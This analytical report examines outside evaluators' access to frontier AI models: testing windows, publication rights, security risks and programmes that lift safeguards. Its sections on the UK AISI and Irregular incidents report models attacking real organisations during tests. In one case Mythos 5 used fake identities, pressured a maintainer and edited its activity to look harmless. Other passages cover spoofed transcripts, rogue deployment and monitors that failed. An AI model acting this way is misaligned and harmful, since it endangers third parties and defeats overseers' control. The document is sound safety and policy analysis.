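System cards list several more cases from 2026, mostly without the terms of access. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April. OpenAI also lists evaluations of that model by the security firm Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, and a test for sandbagging by Apollo. In June Anthropic reported that METR's testing of Mythos 5 was consistent with Anthropic's own view that the model remained well below its engineers at automated AI research. In July UK AISI judged Claude Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 at cyber tasks but modestly worse, according to a passage from the system card quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*.

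The terms of access are clearer for Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days that September, half as long as for AL1, and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | Model | Date | Safeguards removed | Time | Internal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | GPT-5 | July to August 2025 | Unknown | 3 weeks | Reasoning traces, assurance checklist |
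| UK AISI, Apollo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Unknown | Under a week | Unknown |
| METR | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Unknown | 2 weeks | Reasoning traces, assurances |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Unknown | 8 days | Unknown |
| UK AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Unknown | 3 working days | Unknown |
| SecureBio | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Unknown | 8 days | Unknown |
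| METR | Claude Mythos 5 | By June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| METR | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | "Railfree" version | Unknown | Raw reasoning, questionnaire, benchmark scores, incidents |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | Cyber classifiers | Unknown | Written reasoning |
| METR | Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Unknown | 10 business days | Unknown |

Safeguards may have been off in the evaluations marked "Unknown" in the safeguards column. UK AISI says it normally does its cyber testing with classifiers off, so some of its evaluations in the table probably used models with fewer safeguards than the published accounts show.

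The table also shows no sign of developers allowing more time as models become more capable. GPT-5 had the longest known period, in mid-2025, and all the known periods in 2026 are shorter. This is weak evidence of a decline, because the sample is small and skewed towards periods that somebody chose to publish. Still, none of the recent periods seems generous, since models have become harder to test and some recognise tests.

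### Longer access, away from a launch

Evaluators have had more time when their work wasn't tied to a release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, with the raw chain of thought. METR also got non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving.

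The assessment window lasted four weeks. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

Evaluating a single new model could hardly have answered that question, because the answer depends on what the agents can do, whether they might try, and whether the company's monitoring would catch them. Evaluators cannot see that monitoring through an API. METR drew partly on a separate exercise in which it attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring as an embedded red team. An Anthropic employee had started that collaboration independently of the pilot.

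In the longest engagement so far, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

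On time and some kinds of information, this engagement looks closer to AL3 than to anything in the table. But the levels don't fit it well, because Charnock and colleagues designed them for testing a particular model for dangerous capabilities, and METR was studying a company. Nothing published suggests that METR could look inside Anthropic's models or fine-tune them.

It makes sense that developers are more forthcoming when no launch is near. Before a release, each extra week of testing may delay a product and its revenue, and the staff who could help the evaluator are busy. An assessment of the whole company doesn't delay a release, but it also isn't tied to a decision, so the developer can receive a worrying conclusion without having to act on it by a certain date.

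### Who controls what gets published

An evaluator with excellent access may still be unable to publish what it found. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review would check for confidential material and not change METR's conclusions. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result of the review.

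But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. That power was substantial in the Sol evaluation, because METR's verdict relied on scores and incidents that OpenAI had shared with it. METR warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The redactions in OpenAI's case appear to have been modest. Lucas Sato, who answered questions about the GPT-5 report for METR, said the cuts were further details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about the interim report of 1 August. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions, though readers have to take his word for that.

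Anthropic's terms for Opus 5.5 were different. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's system card. Presumably either side could have rejected a version it disliked. This arrangement protects METR from being credited with claims it didn't approve, but it lets Anthropic influence the summary's tone as well as protect confidential information.

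METR got better terms for its pilot with four companies, because none had a right to approve the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits after their comments. They could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves, and each could leave without announcement any time before it approved the use of its information.

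It would be easy to overlook how much a silent exit could distort such a report.

METR let companies withdraw from its report without readers knowing, because it needs good working relationships with developers. A company that expected to come out badly could leave, and the report would then cover only the companies that stayed. All four companies named in the report stayed to the end. METR admits that its need for good relationships also affected smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment.

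For the engagement that ended in October 2026, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. The findings did depend on it, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

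Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

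This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training technique. It is less convincing as a general rule, because almost any good evidence of rapid progress will hint at how the developer achieved it. If developers apply the rule broadly, the public will get the least evidence about the developments that matter most. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access would help a good deal. It could check METR's interpretation without publishing anything sensitive.

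Evaluators can still publish criticism of developers despite these rights. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research was very low. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR published its finding that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

### What evaluators may say about their access

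Even the terms of access can be confidential. This came up in a July 2026 online discussion of whether outside organisations could use Fable 5 without the classifier that covers frontier AI development. The question was especially relevant to METR, which measures how well models do AI research.

A METR staff member wrote that, as far as they knew, METR had not publicly described its level of access, except for models whose evaluations it had already published. They added that always being subject to Fable's safeguards would be pretty bad for METR's ability to measure AI research. Asked whether METR was barred from discussing its access, the staff member said that METR could probably share some things but that they did not remember the exact policy.

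Several people found this troubling. If an evaluator has agreed not to complain publicly about missing access, outsiders can't tell whether it is well equipped or struggling, and the developer feels no pressure to improve. One commenter suggested that an evaluator might have good reasons to be discreet about special access. Another replied that the supposed downside, a few more requests to developers, was trivial because developers could ignore them. Someone in the same discussion said outright that Apollo did not have Fable without the classifier, so the subject was evidently not off limits, at least for Apollo.

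The METR staff member replied that METR usually raises such problems in its evaluation report, where it always states which version it tested. For an unannounced model, they guessed that METR would complain to the developer first and say nothing publicly until release. If METR couldn't rule out an imminent existential risk because of the missing access, it would also tell the government. They stressed that they worked on methods and did not run evaluations themselves.

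The reply is partly right. METR's report did disclose that it had a "railfree" version of Sol, but it didn't define the term, so readers can't tell exactly what METR had access to. METR also doesn't list a report for every model it tests. The dated list of evaluation reports in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5, although METR tested Mythos 5 before launch. The list therefore didn't help people who were asking about one of these models in July.

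A short standard statement would solve most of this. The evaluator could say which classifiers were off, whether it had a version without trained refusals, and for how many days. This would reveal very little that a competitor could use. There may be a better case for secrecy about unrestricted cyber access, since disclosing it could make the evaluator a target for thieves. Disclosing whether an AI research classifier was on doesn't seem to carry the same danger.

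### Who chooses the evaluator

The developer of a closed model chooses which outside evaluators get access before release. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it accepts free access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Its partners in pilot risk assessments have also included Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could invite another evaluator next time without having to explain why.

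METR lists each of its evaluations as either a partnership or having no company involvement. Of the 15 evaluations, 12 are partnerships, including all those of closed models. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which had released the weights, so METR could test the models without asking anyone.

If a developer refuses an evaluator early access, the evaluator can still test the model as an ordinary customer after launch. But by then the model is already on sale, its public safeguards can hide what it is able to do, and the usual rate limits may allow too few runs for a statistically reliable result.

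## What can go wrong when outsiders hold such a model?

Developers have security reasons for turning evaluators away, though they may also want to avoid criticism. Charnock and colleagues, who argue for wider access, accept that an evaluator could misuse a model, leak trade secrets or take what it learns to a rival developer. Hurel and colleagues add that attackers could steal an evaluator's credentials. Preventing this takes developers' staff time.

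Most of these risks are still hypothetical where evaluators are concerned. The serious harm known from 2026 came from several models that attacked real companies and people on the open internet during cyber tests with safeguards switched off. The testers had meant them to attack only simulated targets.

### The developer's case for refusing

Charnock and colleagues give a hypothetical, extreme example in which an evaluator uses a helpful-only model to carry out a real cyberattack. Criminals do misuse ordinary AI products, though. Hurel and colleagues cite one who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate break-ins that may have affected at least 17 organisations. A model without refusals or classifiers would presumably have helped even more.

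A thief who stole an evaluator's API key could use the unguarded model until somebody noticed. Credential theft is well documented in other industries. In August 2025, attackers stole login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used them to copy customer data. Unauthorised users have also reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's business partners use Mythos too, so this doesn't show that an evaluator was at fault.

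Theft of the weights would be worse, since the thief could run the model indefinitely and train away its remaining safeguards. Evaluators who only send prompts to the developer's servers never have the weights. But in February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is the only real case Hurel and colleagues describe that began with a developer giving researchers a model.

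Trade secrets can leak without anyone copying a file. Researchers have extracted part of a commercial language model by querying it, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could work out a model's size and architecture from log-probabilities. They give no example from AI of an evaluator carrying knowledge from one developer to a rival, but such a leak would be hard to prove because remembering a useful technique leaves no record. METR saw non-public information from four competing developers in its pilot, so the opportunity exists.

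A smaller but certain drawback is that staff have to set up and supervise the access, and the few with relevant experience may be busy. Charnock and colleagues also mention that a developer's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. That isn't a security risk, though a developer can fairly ask for time to fix a flaw before an evaluator publishes it.

Hurel and colleagues tried to rank these dangers in their May 2026 report for RUSI's Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce, which had Google's support. They drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts to rate how much each kind of access would contribute to risks such as theft, tampering and accidental exposure. They consider the ability to change a model's weights or safety controls the most dangerous and plain querying among the least, though they still give querying a high rating for jailbreaks. They caution that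 the ratings are only indicative and that disclosure of incidents is limited, so the lack of known cases involving evaluators is weak evidence that there have been none.

The taskforce uses the levels AL1 to AL3 from Charnock and colleagues, with some differences. For example, it places access to the raw chain of thought at AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include the chain of thought at AL1. Two people could therefore use the same label for different kinds of access.

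A more important limitation is that the report focuses on human attackers and human mistakes and mostly leaves out misbehaviour by the model itself. Its ratings for giving a model tools and network access include no entry for real-world attacks. By the time the report came out, Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during tests in January and April, but neither Anthropic nor its contractor had noticed.

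### UK AISI's test of 25 to 28 July

UK AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

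That makes 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 (about 21%) and 1 of 35 for Sol (about 3%). These percentages are weak evidence of how often either model would do this elsewhere, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single agent also took most of the actions, in one long effort.

In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found that no real-world harm had resulted, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

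Internet access made the attacks possible, but other mistakes contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within the rules. But other agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs live. Its security team found out about the attacks on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. It shut everything down within an hour.

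UK AISI worked with GitHub, where much of this had happened, to remove what the agents had left behind. It also began auditing past evaluations and planned an independent review by METR. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. On the same day, a second testing organisation reported further attacks on outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

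### The breaches at Irregular

Several other cases involve one contractor, the security firm Irregular, which builds and runs cyber tests for leading developers. They came to light after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

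Irregular had built the test environments, and Anthropic supplied the prompt. Anthropic's classifiers and usual monitoring were off, but the models still had their safety training. The prompt described the models' environment as a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

| Model | What it did | When signs emerged that the target was real |
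|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's stolen credentials | Kept describing its surroundings as simulated |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

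By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Its original search had missed the transcripts of that incident. Anthropic then searched a broader set of about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. It withdrew that account in September, after re-running Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it carried on in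 most of the re-runs.

A closed network would still have prevented all four incidents, but the new findings suggest that correcting a misleading prompt won't be enough. In a simulated version of a similar task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The developers blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular said the incidents weren't sandbox escapes or sophisticated attacks, and that it had no open issues left. One contractor's set-up therefore affected at least three competing developers.

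### Is this a reason to keep outsiders away?

Developers also make mistakes in such testing, which weakens any argument that they should do it themselves. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. Anthropic shared responsibility for the mistakes at Irregular, because it wrote the prompt that wrongly said there was no internet access, and neither company had properly checked the network.

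Outside testing creates more environments that someone has to secure. Anthropic admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties, in its company-wide security drive in the spring. It also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it reported in July. Keeping those safeguards on would make the tests safer, but the tests are meant to show what the models do without them.

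The depth of access doesn't seem to have mattered. The published accounts describe agents working on tasks, which requires only black-box access, the lowest of the taskforce's levels. The danger came from combining a hard task, an open network and a capable model without classifiers. A researcher who studies the internals of a model with no tools would have AL3 access and a better chance of stealing secrets, but that model couldn't break into anyone's database.

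### Anthropic's halt and its new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began reviewing transcripts. The internal evaluations soon resumed, but Reuters reported that outside tests of unreleased models stayed on hold for several weeks. Anthropic announced on 31 August that those tests had resumed.

The halt didn't prevent UK AISI's incident, which began two days later in its own research environment and involved a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had already launched. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Hurel and colleagues had recommended in May that developers and evaluators share information about incidents, and a faster warning might have made UK AISI more careful. But OpenAI's disclosure was already public, and UK AISI had chosen to leave internet access on.

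According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to the same practices. By default, the evaluator runs the test in a hardened sandbox that connects only to the model's API, and keeps the API keys where the model can't reach them. Before the test, the evaluator has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape, under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for a solution.

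The prompt has to specify which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the network turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but the false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as fake. During the test, a monitor given the permitted scope checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

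Anthropic may still allow internet access if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop out-of-scope actions. The practices don't apply to customers using models with safeguards, such as Fable 5. Anthropic was still preparing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5.

These checks take time that evaluators often don't have. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, so a day spent on escape attempts would have used up a third of its access. An evaluator can prepare much of the sandbox with older models, but still has to test the new model to find out whether it can escape.

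### What the protections cost an evaluator

Network isolation mainly protects people outside the test from the model, and makes it harder to smuggle data out. But isolation makes the test less realistic, because human attackers can look things up and download tools. An evaluator can install tools in advance, but may underestimate what the model can do if it leaves out something the model needs. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw.

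To protect the weights, a developer can keep them on its own servers and have evaluators work through an interface that logs every session. The logs also make it easier to spot misuse, stolen access keys and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. But the developer can then see the evaluator's test questions and could, in principle, train its next model to do well on them. If the developer also limits the number of queries, the evaluator may have too few runs to find rare behaviour.

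Logs are less reliable when the user is an AI agent. METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from Anthropic's own incidents. But its monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led them to classify everything as simulated. A record of network traffic stored outside the agent's reach should be harder to fake. Live monitors that stop legitimate runs by mistake also lower the model's score, just as a classifier would.

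A developer can reduce insider misuse and credential theft by giving access only to named, screened staff with hardware security keys, and by making their accounts expire automatically. A government institute can probably meet these requirements more easily than a small research group that relies on short-term collaborators. Vetting evaluators once, in advance, might reduce the burden. Expiring accounts also make it harder to repeat an experiment later.

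Outsiders who work on site can see documents and internal systems that a developer won't send out. Charnock and colleagues point to review rooms, escorts and bans on connecting outside devices, which other industries use. METR spent six unpaid days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator working on site has to spare staff, may have to leave its own equipment behind, and depends on its host for access.

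Secure enclaves could eventually make some of this unnecessary. They are protected areas of a computer's hardware that run a program while hiding its contents from the rest of the machine. In principle, an evaluator could test a model's weights without either side seeing the other's material, which would make white-box access safer for the developer. But Charnock and colleagues say that such tools still need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time. An evaluator might also struggle to debug a test that it can't fully observe.

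Contracts can cover what technical measures can't, such as information that evaluators remember. A developer can require confidentiality, deletion of data and prompt notice of a breach, but enforcing the contract after a leak won't undo it. Evaluators may have to give up some of their freedom to publish, as METR did with OpenAI. Hurel and colleagues also suggest liability waivers for good-faith research. These would protect an evaluator from claims by the developer, but presumably not from claims by a company whose systems the evaluator broke into during a test.

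The taskforce's list of protections makes the developer responsible for every technical control, which makes sense when evaluators log in to the developer's servers. But UK AISI and Irregular ran the agents in their own environments, where the developer didn't control the network. Anthropic's practices make the evaluator responsible for the controls there, and no independent regulator checks whether the environment is safe, as The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies* points out.

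## Can a researcher have the safeguards lifted on a model already released?

Yes, a researcher who passes the developer's checks can have safeguards lifted for cybersecurity and, more recently, for biology. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that reduce the cyber safeguards for vetted users, and Anthropic has another for life scientists. But Anthropic has not announced a programme to lift its limits on Claude Fable 5's help with AI development, which can affect AI safety research. Anyone who needs those limits lifted has to make a private arrangement.

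### The cyber programmes

Outside organisations can apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. "Unrestricted" presumably means without the cyber safeguards, since there is no sign that OpenAI also lifts its biology limits for them. In September 2026 OpenAI announced plans to widen access and loosen its cyber safeguards through another programme, Daybreak.

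More information is public about Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which is open to paying customers. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
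| Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None (the US government takes part in the review) |

Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so the biology classifiers still apply to members' questions about research biology. By default it keeps members' traffic to look for misuse, and it warns that its classifiers will sometimes block work that a tier allows.

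An independent researcher can apply for Defense Access with a photo ID and a description of the work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes hitting a cyber block in Claude Code and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after registering for the programme's earlier, single-tier version.

Red Team Access, the second tier, is much harder to get, and AI control researchers only partly fit it. To test whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model, they may ask a model to write sabotaged code, which looks more like the offensive work this tier covers than the defensive work the first tier covers. But Anthropic intends Red Team Access for penetration-testing firms and in-house red teams. An in-house team has to document its organisation's security programme, for example with an ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that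 has run for a year. It also needs background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Published research counts as evidence of the team's skill, which would help a safety group, but a small non-profit may not meet the other requirements.

Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rules, organisations whose main business isn't defence may not be eligible. Anthropic considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

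### Project Glasswing

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners itself, based on how much damage an attack on them could do. On 2 June 2026 it said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

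No AI safety group could meet that standard. Cleo Nardo had expected security to be the main obstacle to outsiders' access to the best models, but concluded in *Model access for third-parties* (2026) that even the best security would not have got a small safety group into Glasswing, because Anthropic was selecting for critical infrastructure. Since October, Glasswing members have belonged to the Specialized Access tier, and they don't need new approval for current models.

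### Biology and free credits

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests, then retrained them in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests fell back to another model in Anthropic's testing. The improvement mostly helps students and people with health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology.

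The Life Sciences Verification Program now offers professionals Mythos with looser biology safeguards and all other safeguards in place. Anthropic, in partnership with the US government, had enrolled the first participants by September, and life scientists could apply by November. It is unclear whether someone who tests models for biological risk but doesn't develop medicines would count as a life scientist.

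Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes an AI for Science programme that gives free credits to researchers on high-impact scientific projects, and a discounted subscription for scientists. Both make the model cheaper, but Anthropic doesn't mention any change to the safeguards, so recipients presumably face the same classifiers as everyone else.

### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Fable's system card, which Willison (2026) quotes, disclosed that Anthropic would limit the model's help with frontier language model development, including distributed training infrastructure. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rivals who would ignore its terms of service. Unlike the cyber and biology blocks, these limits initially came without notice to users. Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse.

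A secretly weakened answer is worse for a researcher than a refusal, because nothing shows that it should be excluded from the results. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried about harm to academic benchmarking and public-interest AI research.

Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. But an average over all customers is a poor guide to how often researchers would be affected. If, hypothetically, people who train language models sent 0.1% of all requests and every affected request came from them, they would get weakened answers 30% of the time.

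The backlash began within hours of the launch and included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged cyber and biology requests already did.

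The change let researchers tell when the limits affected them, but those limits might also block more of their work. In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrow. Anthropic told Goldman to expect more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

### What researchers reported in July 2026

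Fable 5 returned from its June suspension with an additional cyber classifier, which Anthropic had trained to stop a bypass. Anthropic said the bypass involved only routine defensive work. Researchers then described their experiences in the discussion under Nardo's essay. Those who replied were not a random sample, so their accounts can show that problems existed but not how common they were.

The clearest complaint came from a researcher at Redwood Research, who wrote that cyber safeguards had recently been a huge issue for Redwood's control work, including on Opus 4.8. The researcher added, with less certainty, that Fable's safeguards interfered with a broader range of its work. At the time, Anthropic already offered its verification programme for Opus and Sonnet models, though not for Fable. So either Redwood wasn't in the programme or the programme didn't lift enough of the safeguards.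 If Redwood wasn't in it, it might only need to apply.

The METR employee's remark about measuring AI research came from the same discussion. The remark was conditional, so it doesn't show that METR was subject to Fable's safeguards. The statement that Apollo lacked access without the classifiers is stronger evidence, but it doesn't show how much of Apollo's work the classifiers disrupted.

The safeguards also blocked some work unrelated to cyberattacks or training models. A researcher at Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, was blocked fairly often over about five days of using Fable to review documents and think through arguments, and suspected that some of the blocks were false positives from the biology classifier. Another user lost access to Fable after asking about a Forethought paper's claim that the human brain is undertrained. A third user tried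 to reproduce this and was blocked when the model began to write about spiking neural networks, which imitate brain cells. The same subject was not blocked in Claude Code or the API, so the safeguards apparently differed between Anthropic's products.

Reports on AI development itself conflict. One researcher called Fable unusable for anything involving pretraining, even of toy models, but then checked and found they had tried fewer prompts than they remembered. The refusals came in a long conversation that had started with Opus, and something earlier in it may have triggered the classifier. After those refusals, the researcher stopped using Fable for such work because they feared it would silently sabotage the work even when it accepted a prompt.

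Another user had put about 2 million tokens through Fable that day without being blocked. The user was doing interpretability work, the study of what happens inside a model, on GPT-2, several other small models and a custom architecture. They kept the wording as neutral as possible, which may have helped avoid blocks.

These accounts suggest that Fable was unpredictable, which is a problem for someone planning a long experiment, but they don't support the claim that it refused all machine learning research. One commenter pointed to the cyber programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic but couldn't recall an equivalent programme for reducing the safeguards on AI research.

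### Has Anthropic offered an exemption since?

A safety researcher apparently can't have the safeguards lifted on a released model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 in September, it announced changes to the cyber, biology and distillation safeguards but didn't mention AI development, so it is unclear whether it kept, narrowed or dropped the limits in that area. The Cyber Verification Program now covers Opus 5.5, but only for cyber work. In November Anthropic named two routes to Mythos 5.2, one for cyber defenders and one for life scientists.

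The other July complaints probably matter less now. Besides the improvement in biology, Claude Code users can expect around 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1. The model is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic still sends penetration testing and exploit writing to its Opus models.

To prevent distillation, Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit Claude's earlier context while keeping the record of its thinking. This could make research harder, because researchers sometimes edit a conversation this way to see how a model reacts to something it never said. Existing accounts can still do this for now, but not with future models.

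### Private arrangements

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, became a contractor at Anthropic to get the same model access as its employees. He was studying whether scheming could arise fairly naturally in Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had already released. He had done almost all of the project at Redwood, and expected the new access to let him redo some experiments in better, simpler ways and add others.

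The term "employee-level" doesn't specify which safeguards were off for Greenblatt. He published the confidentiality section of his contract, which binds him even after the work ends, and said he had no obligation to avoid disparaging Anthropic. He asked for as little pay as possible and received no equity. Anthropic's communications team reviewed his announcement.

Greenblatt argued that such arrangements let outside researchers avoid some of the conflicts of interest that come with a job at a developer. Others replied that most of the conflict remains, because a researcher who wants access again has a reason not to criticise the company. Greenblatt accepted that this incentive exists, but said it affects anyone whose research depends on a developer's help, contractor or not. The contract doesn't create the incentive, but the example could strengthen it by showing other researchers what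 good relations with Anthropic can bring.

OpenAI gave a small group of safety researchers GPT-4 before its release, under an agreement that kept the programme secret, and in 2023 it let some academics fine-tune the model. In the July discussion, one commenter recalled that outsiders could get the GPT-4 base model just by asking, but that developers were much less willing to share helpful-only models. Personal contacts may no longer be enough, now that the US government has a say in who receives some models.

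### Nardo's model access gap

Nardo is less concerned with testing models than with using them to do research. The essay calls the difference between the models that a developer's staff can use and those available to outsiders the "model access gap". The outsiders are mainly safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and grantmakers, while the public, rival developers and governments are excluded. Nardo lists five causes, with the most serious first:

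1. The developer never releases its best models, or releases them only to partners such as the military.
2. It releases them long after its own staff have started using them.
3. It adds safeguards that don't apply to its staff.
4. High prices or rate limits stop outsiders from using the models as heavily.
5. Outsiders can't fine-tune the models, or otherwise adapt them, for their own tasks.

Nardo expects public models to lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and uses forecasts from the AI Futures model to estimate how much that would disadvantage outside researchers. The forecasts are for "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software research. An uplift of 84 means that a week of research with AI produces the same amount as 84 weeks without it. The last two columns below show the insiders' uplift divided by the outsiders'.

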